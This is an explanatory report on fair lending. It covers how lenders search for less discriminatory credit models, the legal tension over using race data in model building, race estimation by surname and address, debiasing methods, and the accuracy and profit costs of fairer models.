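| Loss of up to 2 percentage points | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
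| Within the original's confidence interval (0.485 to 0.515) | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Better than an earlier model (0.47) | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |

Even "2%" is ambiguous, since it can mean 2% of the original score or two percentage points. Some lenders measure performance by AUC or KS, others use plain accuracy, and a few forecast the dollars lost, so their tolerances are hard to compare.

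A rule that allows no loss in performance largely decides the outcome before the search for a fairer model begins. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) explains that the team built the original to do as well as possible on the chosen measure, so a fairer alternative will often score lower on it. If a team picks the top scorer out of many candidates, part of that model's lead may also come from chance features of the test data and disappear when the model is used on real applicants.

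### The comparison with model drift

Models become less accurate after launch as the economy and the applicants change, which practitioners call drift. Two interviewees thought it unjust that lenders tolerate drift but not a similar loss of accuracy to make a model fairer. One of them asked why a lender that lets a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it would not accept a loss of that size to reduce a disparity.

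Some lenders accept this reasoning. Relman Colfax describes how a lender might let a model perform up to 5% worse on later data than on the data used to build it, and apply the same 5% limit to fairer alternatives.

Relman Colfax, the law firm monitoring Upstart, had a long dispute with the company about this. Upstart had agreed to the monitoring in December 2020 with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center. The firm found an AIR below 0.90 for Black applicants and identified a fairer model that it thought viable. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the two sides instead discussed what the company should do in future. Upstart adopted nearly all of the firm's recommendations, but they never agreed on how much performance an alternative model could lose.

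Relman Colfax proposed estimating the range in which the original model's performance would probably fall and accepting any fairer model that scored within it. Upstart wanted to measure the difference in performance between the two models directly. The two methods can lead to opposite decisions about the same fairer model.

Two models tested on the same applicants tend to be lucky or unlucky together. If the test data happen to include many defaulters whom nobody could have predicted, both scores fall. The difference between the scores is therefore more certain than either score alone. If each score has a standard error s, and the correlation between their errors is r, the standard error of the difference is

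s × √(2(1 − r)).

Suppose s is 0.010, r is 0.95 and the fairer model scores 0.008 lower. The original model's 95% range extends about 0.020 either way, so the fairer model's score falls well within it, and Relman Colfax would accept the fairer model. But the standard error of the difference is only about 0.003. The gap is about two and a half times that, so it is probably real, and Upstart could reject the model.

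Upstart has the better statistical argument about whether the models differ. Relman Colfax fairly replies that a real difference can still be too small to matter in practice, and reports that some of its tests, including one on data from a later period, supported this view. But an uncertainty range is an odd way to measure what matters to a business. If the range reflects only sampling error, a lender could narrow it, and so reduce the permitted loss, by testing on more applicants.

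The comparison with drift has its own weaknesses. Lenders tolerate drift partly because building, checking and approving a new model costs money. A 5% limit marks the point at which replacing the model becomes worthwhile, but smaller declines are still losses. Once a search has produced a fairer model, by contrast, the lender has both models ready and can avoid the loss by launching the original. The losses also add up, so a model that starts 2% below the original and then drifts by 5% ends up about 7% below the original's starting level.

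Still, the comparison is a good argument against lenders that accept no loss in performance. A lender that keeps using a model after it has lost 2.5% of its performance can hardly claim that losing a hundredth of that would damage the business. Relman Colfax also doubts that a lender could plausibly call a loss unacceptable while ignoring equal losses elsewhere. To justify a tolerance as large as 5%, however, fair lending staff would need to estimate how much money the fairer model would cost over its lifetime.

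### What moves a decision

A vendor told Black and colleagues that institutions test their models "because they're afraid of regulation." A lawyer said their institution searches for less discriminatory alternatives, and documents those searches, mostly to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam"; it worries less about being sued.

Settlements at other firms help too. One lawyer recalled that the fair lending team used each new settlement to argue internally for higher standards, even when the company was already doing reasonably well. Teams could use the Earnest settlement the same way at any lender that uses data about applicants' colleges.

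Some fair lending staff appeal to colleagues' consciences. One lawyer asked, "Would you really want your grandmother to know that we were doing this?" The need for such appeals suggests that these staff have little formal power, even with the law on their side. Elicitation adds that the result often depended on individuals stubborn enough to keep arguing against their firm's incentives.

Fear of examiners also has limits as a motive, because firms focus on what examiners check. One engineer said that credit model tests mostly covered race and sex, and that firms had little interest in testing for other protected characteristics because regulators seemed satisfied. A lawyer warned that testing without a legal mandate could add legal risk, presumably because the results would show that the firm knew of a disparity.

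It is harder to say how much examinations achieve. Every participant at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a dedicated fair lending unit, which firms outside those laws do not reliably have. But Elicitation acknowledges that the unit did not necessarily change which models a firm launched, and that nobody knows what lenders would have done without supervision. The slowdown in federal examinations since 2025 may provide an answer. If participants were right about their employers' motives, testing should decline most at lenders that state regulators do not examine either.

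### How a memo can replace a fairer model

When a model with a disparate impact is ready for launch, lenders often write a business justification memo for regulators. According to one participant, the memo describes the model, lists its variables and reports its performance and test results. It also records whether staff found any viable LDAs and, if so, why the lender did or did not adopt them.

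Such a memo can be accurate without affecting which model the lender uses. Suppose a lender that accepts no loss of performance finds three fairer models, each with a slightly lower AUC. Staff record that they searched thoroughly and found no viable alternative, and the lender launches the original model. An engineer who had also worked as a regulator said that many institutions want "a credible performance of doing the LDA search" to show regulators, which is very different from wanting to find a better model. Relman Colfax likewise warns that elaborate testing can become "window-dressing" if the rules for accepting an alternative are too strict.

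Some lenders justify a disparity by pointing to projected losses of profit or arguing that their practice is standard in the industry, without looking for alternatives. One lawyer's bank often did not test models that relied on ordinary credit data or standard application information. The lawyer saw little value in the tests, partly because it was unclear what the bank would change afterwards.

However, the wish to satisfy an examiner can also lead to serious work. An engineer at a firm that ran one of the most thorough searches in the study said the firm set a budget, built as many alternative models as the budget allowed, and could then show that it "could not have done any better". This firm also wanted good records to show an examiner, but it assumed that it had to do a real search to produce them.

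Examiners could encourage this by asking lenders to list the AIR and performance of every rejected model in the memo. A reader could then see how much performance the lender had refused to give up for a higher AIR. Rejecting a model that would raise the AIR from 0.75 to 0.85 because it lowers AUC by 0.001 is hard to defend, but a memo that says only "no viable alternative" would not reveal that trade-off.

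### The lenders' case

Lenders have reasonable arguments for keeping the decision with the business. The bank lawyer argued that regulators do not expect a lender to lose money to reduce disparities: "I don't think we have to make unprofitable decisions." This is partly persuasive, since the law does not require lenders to remove every disparity. But a decision can earn less than the best alternative and still be profitable. The argument justifies rejecting a model that would make the loans lose money, but it is much weaker against one that would slightly reduce a healthy profit.

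Accuracy may matter more to some lenders than to others. Upstart depends on banks and investors to fund its loans, and they might withdraw if its predictions became less reliable. Nat Hoopes, the company's head of public policy, adds in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* that the regulators responsible for banks' financial soundness have given no sign of accepting less accurate predictions of default. Hoopes recalls the subprime mortgage crisis, when lenders pursued loan volume without caring whether borrowers could repay.

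Stephen Hayes, a partner at Relman Colfax, replies that a model's measured performance is only an estimate of how it will do in use. He says that if you think half a percentage point on that measure separates profit from loss, you are "probably kidding yourself". Hayes is convincing about small drops in performance, but a fairer model with a KS of 0.40 instead of 0.50 would be a real problem for a lender and its investors.

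Lenders also complain, correctly, that the law does not specify how good an alternative has to be. Gillis and colleagues found official wording that ranges from "equally effective" to "serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect". In a 1988 employment case, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor suggested that an alternative must be equally effective and that its cost matters, but no majority of the Supreme Court joined that view (*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, 2024). Other courts have accepted that a fairer practice may bring some administrative costs. The question still matters for home loans and under many state laws.

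Four interview participants wanted regulators to set a clear threshold. A good precedent for such guidance is the CFPB's paper on estimating race from surname and address. Many lenders began using the method after the paper was published, and participants now regard it as standard. But several experts told American Banker that lenders would game prescribed measures, and Black and colleagues think an official list of methods might have prevented some firms from trying better ones.

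The last argument is that groups default at different rates. One engineer gave the example of Black applicants with lower credit scores, whose observed default risk was also higher, and called this a business justification. The audit by Coots and colleagues partly supports this argument, because the model they trained without race or gender underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Different default rates can explain why approval rates differ, but not whether the gap has to be so large. To find that out, a lender has to check whether another model predicts default about as well with a smaller gap. Some lenders skip this search because they consider the default rates justification enough.

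## Why do lenders pass over bias-reduction methods that may work better?

Lenders that look for a fairer model mostly use a method that some of their own engineers consider obsolete. Newer methods usually need data on applicants' race or sex while the team is building the model. Many lenders believe using such data at that stage would be illegal discrimination, so they settle for the weaker method that their lawyers accept.

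### Two doctrines that pull in opposite directions

To reduce a disparate impact, a lender has to know which applicants belong to which group, so that it can measure the gap and tell whether a change to the model narrows it. But Black and colleagues found in interviews that many firms take the ban on disparate treatment to cover all of model development, not just the decision on each applicant. One bank lawyer said that people in the industry do not think they can factor demographics directly into building a model, even to reduce discrimination.

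If a team uses race only to check and correct drafts of its model, the finished model receives no information about race, and two applicants with identical files get identical scores. The lender has treated nobody differently under a narrow reading of the law, but under a broad reading, race affected every score because it helped to shape the model.

Lawyers have good reason to fear the broad reading. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (Hall, Cox and colleagues, 2021) states that disparate treatment is always illegal in US lending, even without conscious intent, and that no business justification excuses it. A cautious lawyer would therefore rather defend an unfair model built without race data than a fairer one built with it.

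Some legal scholars share this caution. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*, considers it unclear whether an employer may use race in an algorithm to counteract the disparate impact the algorithm would otherwise have. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, find that many fairness techniques conflict with constitutional case law, which demands "individualized consideration" and bars numerical weights for race whatever their purpose. They suggest that cases on government contracting may offer a legal basis for such techniques, because courts there have allowed explicit preferences as a remedy for past discrimination. But the adjustment would have to match the organisation's own responsibility for that discrimination, and a lender founded ten years ago would have little of its own to cite.

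*Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) argues that these scholars should first ask whether a technique discriminates at all, and only then whether affirmative action law can excuse it. The law does not forbid awareness of race. Courts have let employers try to attract a more diverse pool of applicants, for instance. Kim adds that there is no single correct model, so an applicant whom a fairer model refuses was never entitled to approval just because another, equally accurate model would have granted it.

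According to Kim, removing an input that reflects biased judgments, collecting more data on an underrepresented group or redefining what the model predicts should all be lawful, but adjusting scores by race so that each group gets a fixed share of approvals probably is not. Techniques that use race only in training fall in between. They are easier to defend if the designers can give a substantive reason for each change, such as unreliable data, and harder if software adjusts the model until the outcomes are proportional.

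The duty to choose the less discriminatory of two models also supports the view that lenders may lawfully use some demographic data. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes a lender whose own model relies heavily on zip code and saves it the cost of buying credit reports. The paper argues that if a less discriminatory model costs about the same, the law clearly requires the lender to switch. Nobody can tell which model is less discriminatory without comparing their results by race, so at least that use of demographic data must be lawful wherever the duty applies.

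Kim's argument seems stronger for techniques that keep race out of the finished model. But Kim found no case law on the exact point, wrote mainly about employment and constitutional law, and published before the Supreme Court ended race-conscious college admissions in 2023. In *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) also regard the legality of these techniques in lending as unclear. A lender that relied on Kim's argument would risk being the first to have it tested in court.

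The 2026 changes to Regulation B give lenders even more reason to be cautious. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts the largest effects in areas such as credit cards and personal loans. There, a lender that trains a model with race data now takes a legal risk to solve a problem that ECOA, as the CFPB reads it, no longer covers. Mortgage lenders can still be liable for both disparate treatment and disparate impact, as can lenders in many states. Testing for gaps is a smaller step than training a model to close them, and it looks fairly safe. According to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, the Bureau has signalled that lenders may still estimate applicants' demographics and monitor outcomes.

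### A wall between building and testing

Many lenders deal with the conflict by dividing the work between two groups. The first line builds the model, and only the second line, which checks it for legal and other risks, sees demographic data. One engineer told Black and colleagues that the firm did not want anybody putting race or ethnicity into a model.

At some firms the first line can't see the test results either. Another engineer said that if a model did badly, its builders "would just be told to change the model", without learning what was wrong with it. They had to change it, send it back and wait. A vendor said that a lender effectively needs two complete modelling teams, and a lawyer said that explaining a model to the testers takes a lot of time. One engineer, who wanted data scientists to consider fairness from the start, left the company partly because of this arrangement.

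The wall made more sense when models were small and teams could easily produce new versions. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a report from a financial research organisation, points out that the wall also delays the search for an alternative model until late in development. By then the lender may already have validated the original model and would have to validate the new one too. Smaller firms may struggle to find enough skilled people for both teams.

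Some lenders have begun to let their modellers see some results of bias tests. At a few, the first line finishes the best-performing model it can and only then tests it for disparate impact. Another lender gives its modellers an automatic bias estimator, which reports some results without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they may use it. The lawyer who described the tool worried that someone could infer the demographic information by running 150 versions of a model.

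This worry is reasonable. Suppose the tool reports an exact adverse impact ratio (AIR) for Black and White applicants in a test set. If a modeller changes one applicant from refused to approved and the ratio rises, the modeller can infer that the applicant is probably Black. More realistically, a program could submit hundreds of versions of a model and keep whichever changes raised the ratio, which comes close to training the model on race. Limiting queries would make this harder, but it would also stop honest modellers from searching thoroughly. Rounding the ratio would mostly hide individuals in a large test set and still give modellers useful feedback, though it would not satisfy a lawyer who objects to the repeated search.

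### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Even the second line seldom knows applicants' race. Federal rules generally stop lenders from asking, except for home loans and small-business loans. The estimate from surname and address that they use instead is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname with information on where each group lives:

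P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results until they add up to 1.

In an invented case with only two groups, 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans. Multiplying each group's surname share by its neighbourhood rate gives 0.40 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.60 × 1 = 0.6 for White. The estimated chance that the applicant is Black is therefore 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%. The lender can count this person as two thirds of a Black applicant and one third of a White one, or use the more likely label.

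The formula assumes that, within each racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. FinRegLab notes that the method is less reliable for some groups and may get worse as people move, marry and choose names differently. In the data that Coots and colleagues studied, the platform could not infer race for 14.6% of borrowers. It estimated gender from first names and could not do so for 17%.

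Estimates of race that are right on average can still give a badly wrong AIR. Suppose 300 applicants each have a 67% chance of being Black and another 300 each have a 33% chance, and that the first set contains 200 Black and 100 White applicants while the second contains 100 Black and 200 White. In both sets the lender approves 40% of Black applicants and 60% of White ones, so the true AIR is 0.67. It approves 140 people in the first set and 160 in the second. Counting each applicant as partly Black and partly White, according to these probabilities, gives estimated approval rates of 49% for Black applicants and 51% for White ones, for an AIR of 0.96. That is above the 0.90 threshold that Relman Colfax used for Upstart, so it would not prompt a search for a fairer model.

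The error can also go the other way. If the lender approves 40% of the first set and 60% of the second regardless of race, the true AIR is 0.88, but labeling everyone with their more likely race gives 0.67. The size and direction of the error depend on why the lender refuses people, which is what the test is used to find out. Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that studies based on such estimates may greatly understate racial disparities.

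Better data would help, but lenders have little reason to collect it. Black and colleagues write that lenders can ask borrowers for their race, but that regulators' acceptance of BISG encourages them not to. A lender that collects the data must also test it for discrimination. Kumar and colleagues favour collecting more data because outsiders could then check other lenders as they already check mortgage lenders, and developers could choose from more techniques. For traits such as disability, most lenders have neither the data nor a way to estimate it.

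### Why removing one input at a time fails

Most participants described to Black and colleagues a search called drop-one analysis, in which the team removes one input at a time, retrains the model, and checks how performance and the gap between groups have changed. The team puts each input back before testing the next, and leaves out for good any whose removal narrows the gap a lot and lowers performance only a little. The training does not use race, and the lender can explain the change to an examiner in one sentence.

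The method works if a single input causes most of the gap, as Earnest's cohort default rate may have done. It fails when several inputs carry the same information, because retraining shifts the weight to those that remain. For example, if three identical inputs each add 2 points to one group's average risk score, they create a gap of 6 points. If the team drops one and retrains, the other two add 3 points each and the gap is still 6. After testing each input this way, the team concludes that none of them matters.

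Real inputs are rarely identical, but the same thing happens when they overlap. Suppose a lender cannot see applicants' wealth and must estimate it, and two groups differ in average wealth. Each of k inputs, such as savings or local house prices, measures wealth with independent error. If v is the variance of that error divided by the variance of wealth, the gap between the groups in the best linear model's estimates is k ÷ (k + v) times the actual gap. The table sets v at 0.25.

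| Number of inputs that measure wealth | Share of the difference passed on | Share after dropping one input | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 89% | 80% | 10% |
| 3 | 92% | 89% | 4% |
| 10 | 97.6% | 97.3% | 0.3% |

The team could drop inputs in pairs or larger sets, but a model with 500 inputs has 124,750 pairs. It could also drop every input related to wealth, but the model would then lose whatever those inputs add to predicting repayment.

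Talia Gillis of Columbia Law School found this problem in mortgage data, in an experiment that FinRegLab summarises. Gillis built one model to predict default without using race, and another without race or the ten inputs most closely correlated with it. Removing the ten inputs reduced the racial gap in predicted risk only modestly. Gillis also found that ordinary underwriting data predicted whether borrowers were Black better than zip codes did, though lenders usually ban zip codes as a proxy for race. Forbidding a list of variables can therefore leave much of the racial information in a model.

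Lenders can also change an input instead of dropping it. They might count income or length of credit history only up to a cap, or use debt relative to income. This keeps much of the input's predictive value and may reduce the gap, but staff still have to guess which input to change.

Many practitioners know that drop-one analysis is outdated. One engineer called it "an old school method" that no longer works, and another said that lenders using machine learning were moving away from it. Part of the resistance to replacing it is institutional. An engineer who proposed improvements found the fair lending staff defensive and thought their position was paradoxical, because a department that insists it already does everything the law requires cannot easily admit that a better method exists. A vendor said that regulators had not fully approved many of the newer methods.

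### Choosing among finished models

A few participants described a less controversial alternative, a large search in which a lender builds many candidate models and picks the fairest of those that predict well enough. None of the models receives race or sex, and the second line uses demographic data only to calculate each finished model's AIR. The search avoids the main weakness of drop-one analysis because the team changes many things at once and compares whole models. It still depends on luck, since the candidates may all have similar gaps.

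One engineer's firm went further and used the demographic results of each finished model to guide the next round of changes to inputs and settings. The firm's lawyers accepted this because race never entered a model directly. But the lender with the bias estimator limited its modellers' queries to prevent much the same kind of repeated feedback. There is no ruling to guide them, so two careful legal departments can reach opposite conclusions about similar searches.

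Larger searches also help when a lender wants to protect many groups. One engineer described covering a "2 by 7 matrix" of demographics, or 14 groups, and participants said it is hard to reduce every gap at once. If each candidate had an independent, even chance of narrowing or widening each of the 13 gaps with a reference group, only about one in 8,000 would narrow them all. Real gaps tend to move together, so the odds are probably better, but testing a handful of alternatives will seldom be enough.

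### Training a model against an adversary

Other methods use demographic data during training. In joint optimisation, the developer trains a model for two goals at once, such as predicting default and raising the AIR, and sets the weight of each. The software scores each version of the model on both goals and uses the scores to adjust the next version.

Adversarial debiasing reaches a similar result with two models. The underwriting model predicts default. The second model, the adversary, sees only the resulting scores and tries to guess each applicant's race. If it guesses well, the scores contain racial information. The software then adjusts the underwriting model to make

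L(default) − λ × L(adversary)

as small as possible. Here L stands for each model's prediction error, and λ is the weight on fairness. The adversary retrains on the new scores, and the two models continue in turn. Developers usually repeat the process with several values of λ and choose from the resulting models. The lender discards the adversary before using the underwriting model, which never receives an applicant's race.

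In the two-group example from the beginning, an adversary that guesses group A for every 5% score and group B for every 20% score is correct for 140 of 200 people, or 70%. To lower that accuracy to 50%, the underwriting model would have to give both groups the same mix of scores, and it would lose its calibration because the groups default at different rates.

A small λ may remove racial information that adds little to the prediction of default. A very large λ forces approval rates towards equality regardless of actual risk, and Kim considers the legal position weakest in that case. A lender that wants to use the method therefore has technical and legal reasons to keep λ modest and to check calibration for every group.

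FinRegLab and outside researchers compared the two approaches. Traditional changes to a few inputs made the model predict worse and improved fairness little or not at all. Automated methods, including the two just described, produced alternatives with larger gains in fairness and smaller losses in predictive performance. FinRegLab did not test every method or fully evaluate each alternative. Sceptics also suspect that some of these models reweight inputs in ways a lender could not justify, or may not stay fair when the economy changes. A lender could check whether the alternatives stay fair by testing them on loans from a different period.

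Practitioners' experience supports this, though it is weaker evidence. One engineer's firm used generative adversarial networks, a related technique, and found them "way more impactful than the old drop-one analysis", but gave no figures. FinRegLab noted in 2023 that lenders adopting machine learning had become more comfortable with letting compliance teams use such methods, while still barring model-building teams from using them. This compromise between the two doctrines keeps model building separate from compliance work.

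### What happened to prices under a race-blind model

Leaving race and sex out of a model can also lead lenders to misprice loans. Coots and colleagues examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US platform had issued in 2019. They reasoned that if a lender judges risk accurately and faces competition, it should earn about the same return on every group. A higher return on one group suggests that the group paid too much for its risk. They measured return as the internal rate of return, the yearly discount rate at which a loan's repayments are worth the sum lent. A lender that lends $100 and gets back $108.30 a year later earns 8.3%.

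The platform earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. Black borrowers and men therefore got cheaper loans, relative to their risk, than other borrowers did. The last two columns of the table show the changes Coots and colleagues would expect if the model used race and gender.

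| Borrowers | Default rate | Average annual rate (APR) | Change in approval rate, percentage points | Change in average APR, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | about +1 | little change |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | about +1 | little change |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | about +1 | little change |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | about −3 | +0.8 |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | about +1.5 | little change |
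| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | about −0.5 | +0.3 |

Men defaulted more often than women but paid almost the same rate. Black borrowers defaulted more often than Hispanic borrowers and paid slightly less.

Coots and colleagues tested two other explanations for the differences in return. A risk-averse lender might accept a lower return from safer groups, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, and the platform aimed for higher returns from them. Black borrowers and men might also have been better at shopping around. The researchers used later applications to estimate what returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the first offer, and found the same pattern.

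The most likely cause is miscalibration. As described earlier, a model without race or gender underestimated Black borrowers' risk and slightly overestimated women's. This can happen even if the team makes no mistake. Suppose 80 White borrowers and 20 Black borrowers have identical files, but the White borrowers have a 10% risk of default and the Black borrowers have a 15% risk. A model that does not use race gives everyone the average, 11%, which is 4 points too low for the Black borrowers and 1 point too high for the White borrowers. Adding race would let the model correct both errors.

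Such a difference may have an underlying cause other than race. Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers with the same income may differ in whether friends or relatives can help them through a bad month.

The correction would help women by getting more of them loans, but it would hurt Black applicants. On the average Black borrower's loan of about $8,700, the extra 0.8 percentage points would add roughly $70 in interest over a year if the balance stayed the same. Joint optimisation could use the same demographic data to raise Black applicants' approval rate instead, at the risk of worsening calibration. Who benefits from the data therefore also depends on what the lender decides the model should aim for.

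The evidence on miscalibration is indirect. The platform gave the researchers the inputs to its model but withheld the risk scores, so they trained their own model. As a check, they compared borrowers who paid the same interest rate, since the platform should have considered them about equally risky. Black borrowers still defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. The platform's model was therefore likely miscalibrated too, but the comparison cannot show by how much.

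The researchers also had to use inferred race and gender, both to measure the gaps and to train the corrected model. Their test of returns covers only people who received loans, so it would not detect a lender that refused creditworthy Black applicants but priced the loans it made fairly. The borrowers were repaying during the pandemic, which may have affected some groups more than others. Still, Coots and colleagues cite other research in which credit scores underestimated Black borrowers' risk and overestimated women's, so the pattern is probably not limited to one platform.

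## How much accuracy or profit does a fairer lending model cost?

Experiments on public data usually produce a fairer model that predicts about as well as the original. But at the online lender Upstart, a modestly fairer model might have cost investors 3.6% of their expected profit, and a much fairer one 12.2%.

The "cost" of a fairer lending model can mean four things. Model error is how much worse the fairer model predicts what borrowers will do. Lost profit is the money the lender or its investors lose because of those worse predictions. Engineering cost is the staff time and computing needed to find, check and maintain the model. Legal risk is the amount the lender can expect to pay in penalties and lawsuits, which a fairer model may lower or, if the team used race in training, raise. Researchers mostly measure model error because they need only a data set to do so, though some arithmetic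 is needed to convert that error into money.

### The break-even risk

Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender a share r of the sum lent, after funding costs, and a default loses a share L. For an applicant whose risk of default is p, the expected profit per dollar lent is

(1 − p) × r − p × L.

Expected profit is zero when the default risk p equals r ÷ (r + L). If r is 0.10 and L is 0.60, the break-even risk is 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or 14.3%, and one default cancels the profit on six repaid loans. The table shows the average profit on a $10,000 loan at these values of r and L.

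| Risk of default | Expected profit on a $10,000 loan |
|---|---|
| 5% | $650 |
| 13% | $90 |
| 14.3% | $0 |
| 16% | −$120 |
| 20% | −$400 |
| 30% | −$1,100 |

Each extra percentage point of risk costs the lender $70. Approving an applicant with a 16% risk loses $120 on average, which a lender might never notice among thousands of loans. Approving one with a 30% risk loses about nine times as much.

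A fairer model often replaces some borrowers with others. Suppose a lender makes a profit of $2.9 million on 5,000 loans with an average default risk of 6%. If a fairer model replaces 100 borrowers whose risk is 13% with 100 whose risk is 16%, the lender loses $21,000, or 0.7% of its profit. If the new borrowers' risk is 30%, it loses $119,000, or 4.1%. The same number of decisions change in both cases, so a team can learn little about the cost from that number alone.

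A lender that prices loans by risk could instead approve the applicant with a 16% risk and raise its margin from 10% to 11.4%, breaking even at the borrower's expense. The lender also never knows an applicant's true risk. If its model overestimates risk for some group, an applicant scored at 16% may have a true risk of 13%, and approving the loan would earn $90 instead of losing $120.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, derive the same cut-off. In their experiments, they use the rule of thumb that a lender needs three good accounts to make up for one default, which puts the break-even risk at 25%. To simulate tighter credit, they raise the number to five, which lowers the break-even risk to 16.7%. They note that stricter cut-offs typically widen the gaps between groups. A lender's approvals can therefore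 become less equal in a downturn even if its scoring model stays the same.

### Why equally accurate models can treat groups differently

Applicants close to the cut-off have little effect on profit, but small changes to a model easily move them across it. If a team retrains its model on a slightly different sample of past loans, someone who scored 14% may now score 15%. The new model corrects some of the old one's mistakes about these applicants and makes some new ones, so overall accuracy hardly changes. But the gap between groups can change a lot, depending on which applicants crossed the cut-off.

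Suppose two models each refuse 60 of 1,000 good borrowers. One refuses 20 of the 500 men and 40 of the 500 women, while the other refuses 30 of each. If they are equally good at spotting defaulters, they are equally accurate, so a team that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" for cases like this, where equally accurate models make different decisions.

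Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much equally plausible models differ. They drew samples of 3,000 people from three public data sets and retrained three common kinds of model thousands of times on each sample, producing about four million models. The gap in selection rates between White people and everyone else often varied by about 20% between the fairest and the least fair model. Accuracy varied by less than 5% in almost every case. The main exception was the random forest model on mortgage data, where choosing the fairest version might have reduced accuracy by about 5%.

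These are the extremes among thousands of models, so an ordinary search would gain less. The data also differ from a lender's because none of the three datasets records whether anybody repaid a loan. One records whether people earn over $50,000, another whether people in Alabama have a job, and the third whether applications for New York mortgages in 2017 led to a loan. Hays and colleagues add that lenders often have hundreds of thousands or millions of records, and that models trained on so much data would probably differ less from one another.

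### How a search works and when it can stop

To search for a less discriminatory algorithm (LDA), a team first produces candidate models by retraining the same kind of model on different samples, leaving out inputs, changing the model's settings or trying other kinds of model. It then sets a tolerance, the loss of performance it will accept. Black and colleagues found that the details vary widely between firms. Among the candidates within that tolerance, the team picks the one with the smallest gap between groups and confirms the result on data not used in the search.

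The confirmation matters because the lowest of many measured gaps is partly due to luck. If 100 models all have a true gap of 10 percentage points, and each measurement is off by about 1 point in a random direction, the lowest measured gap will be around 7.5 points, even though all the models are equally fair.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested how much of the gain remains on new data. They retrained a model 100 times, chose the version with the smallest gap on one part of the data, and measured that version again on another part. The table compares its results on the income data with the average of the 100 models. Utility, their measure of performance, rises when a model selects the right people and falls when it selects the wrong ones.

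| Kind of model | Change in the gap | Change in utility | How often the chosen model was also the fairest on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest | −1.0 point | +0.012 | 37% |

The fairness gains are real but mostly small, and only logistic regression clearly lost performance as a result. On a second data set of 1,000 German credit applicants, the search produced no significant improvement, partly because the gap was already tiny.

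With random forests, the search passed over a fairer model nearly two times out of three (last column), even though the researchers were trying to pick the fairest. So if a lender's records show that it rejected a model that later turned out to be fairer, that is weak evidence of bad faith.

A search could in principle go on forever, and lenders have complained that nobody has told them when they may stop. Hays and colleagues propose a rule for random retraining. A lender should continue as long as the expected reduction in the gap, multiplied by the value it places on each point of reduction, exceeds the cost of training another model. The lender cannot know the expected reduction, but it can put a ceiling on it. If the smallest gap after t models is u, then with 95% confidence the next model will on average narrow it by no more than

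u × [1 − (1 + (t − 1) ÷ 0.05)^(−1/(t − 1))].

The part in square brackets is an upper bound on the chance that the next model beats the best so far. It is multiplied by u because a gap can shrink by at most its full size. With a best gap of 5 points, the ceiling is 0.37 points after 100 models and 0.05 points after 1,000. The lender can check the ceiling after every model without weakening the guarantee, provided the random error in the best measured gap behaves in a fairly ordinary way as the search goes on.

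The ceiling is conservative because it allows that any better model might have no gap at all. In the experiments, the true gain fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. This suggests that a lender that has retrained its model a few hundred times has probably achieved most of the gain available from retraining, and could then try something else, such as new inputs. The guarantee does not cover a team that uses each model's results to design the next, as a skilled engineer normally would.

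The rule can also reveal a lender's priorities. Suppose another model would cost $50 to train and could be expected to narrow the gap by 0.1 points. A lender that chooses not to train it evidently values narrowing the gap by a full point at less than $500.

### The formal limits

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that a lender can hardly call its model "necessary" if it could, with reasonable effort, find an equally accurate model with less disparate effect. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas show why it is hard to check whether such a model exists.

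Suppose someone sues a lender and offers the court a rival model, and the court measures the model's accuracy on the lender's old loans and its approval gap on people who have applied since. A rule that approves old borrowers only if they repaid, and approves everyone who has applied since, would score 100% accuracy and a zero gap, but it would be useless for the next applicant. No set of scores on existing data can rule out every trick of this kind.

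Laufer and colleagues therefore define an LDA as a model that can reasonably be expected, in future, to be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller gap. A lender can estimate this before launch by testing the model on data held back from training. In court, both sides have already seen all the data, so a judge has to rely on signs such as the model's complexity. A complex neural network that beats a simple model on old data may just have memorised those data.

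Two models may also look equally fair when the lender chooses between them, and a year of new applications may then show that the one it rejected was fairer. Judging the lender's choice on the new data would help future applicants, but it would hold the lender responsible for something it could not have known. Laufer and colleagues leave it to the courts to decide whether the new data should count.

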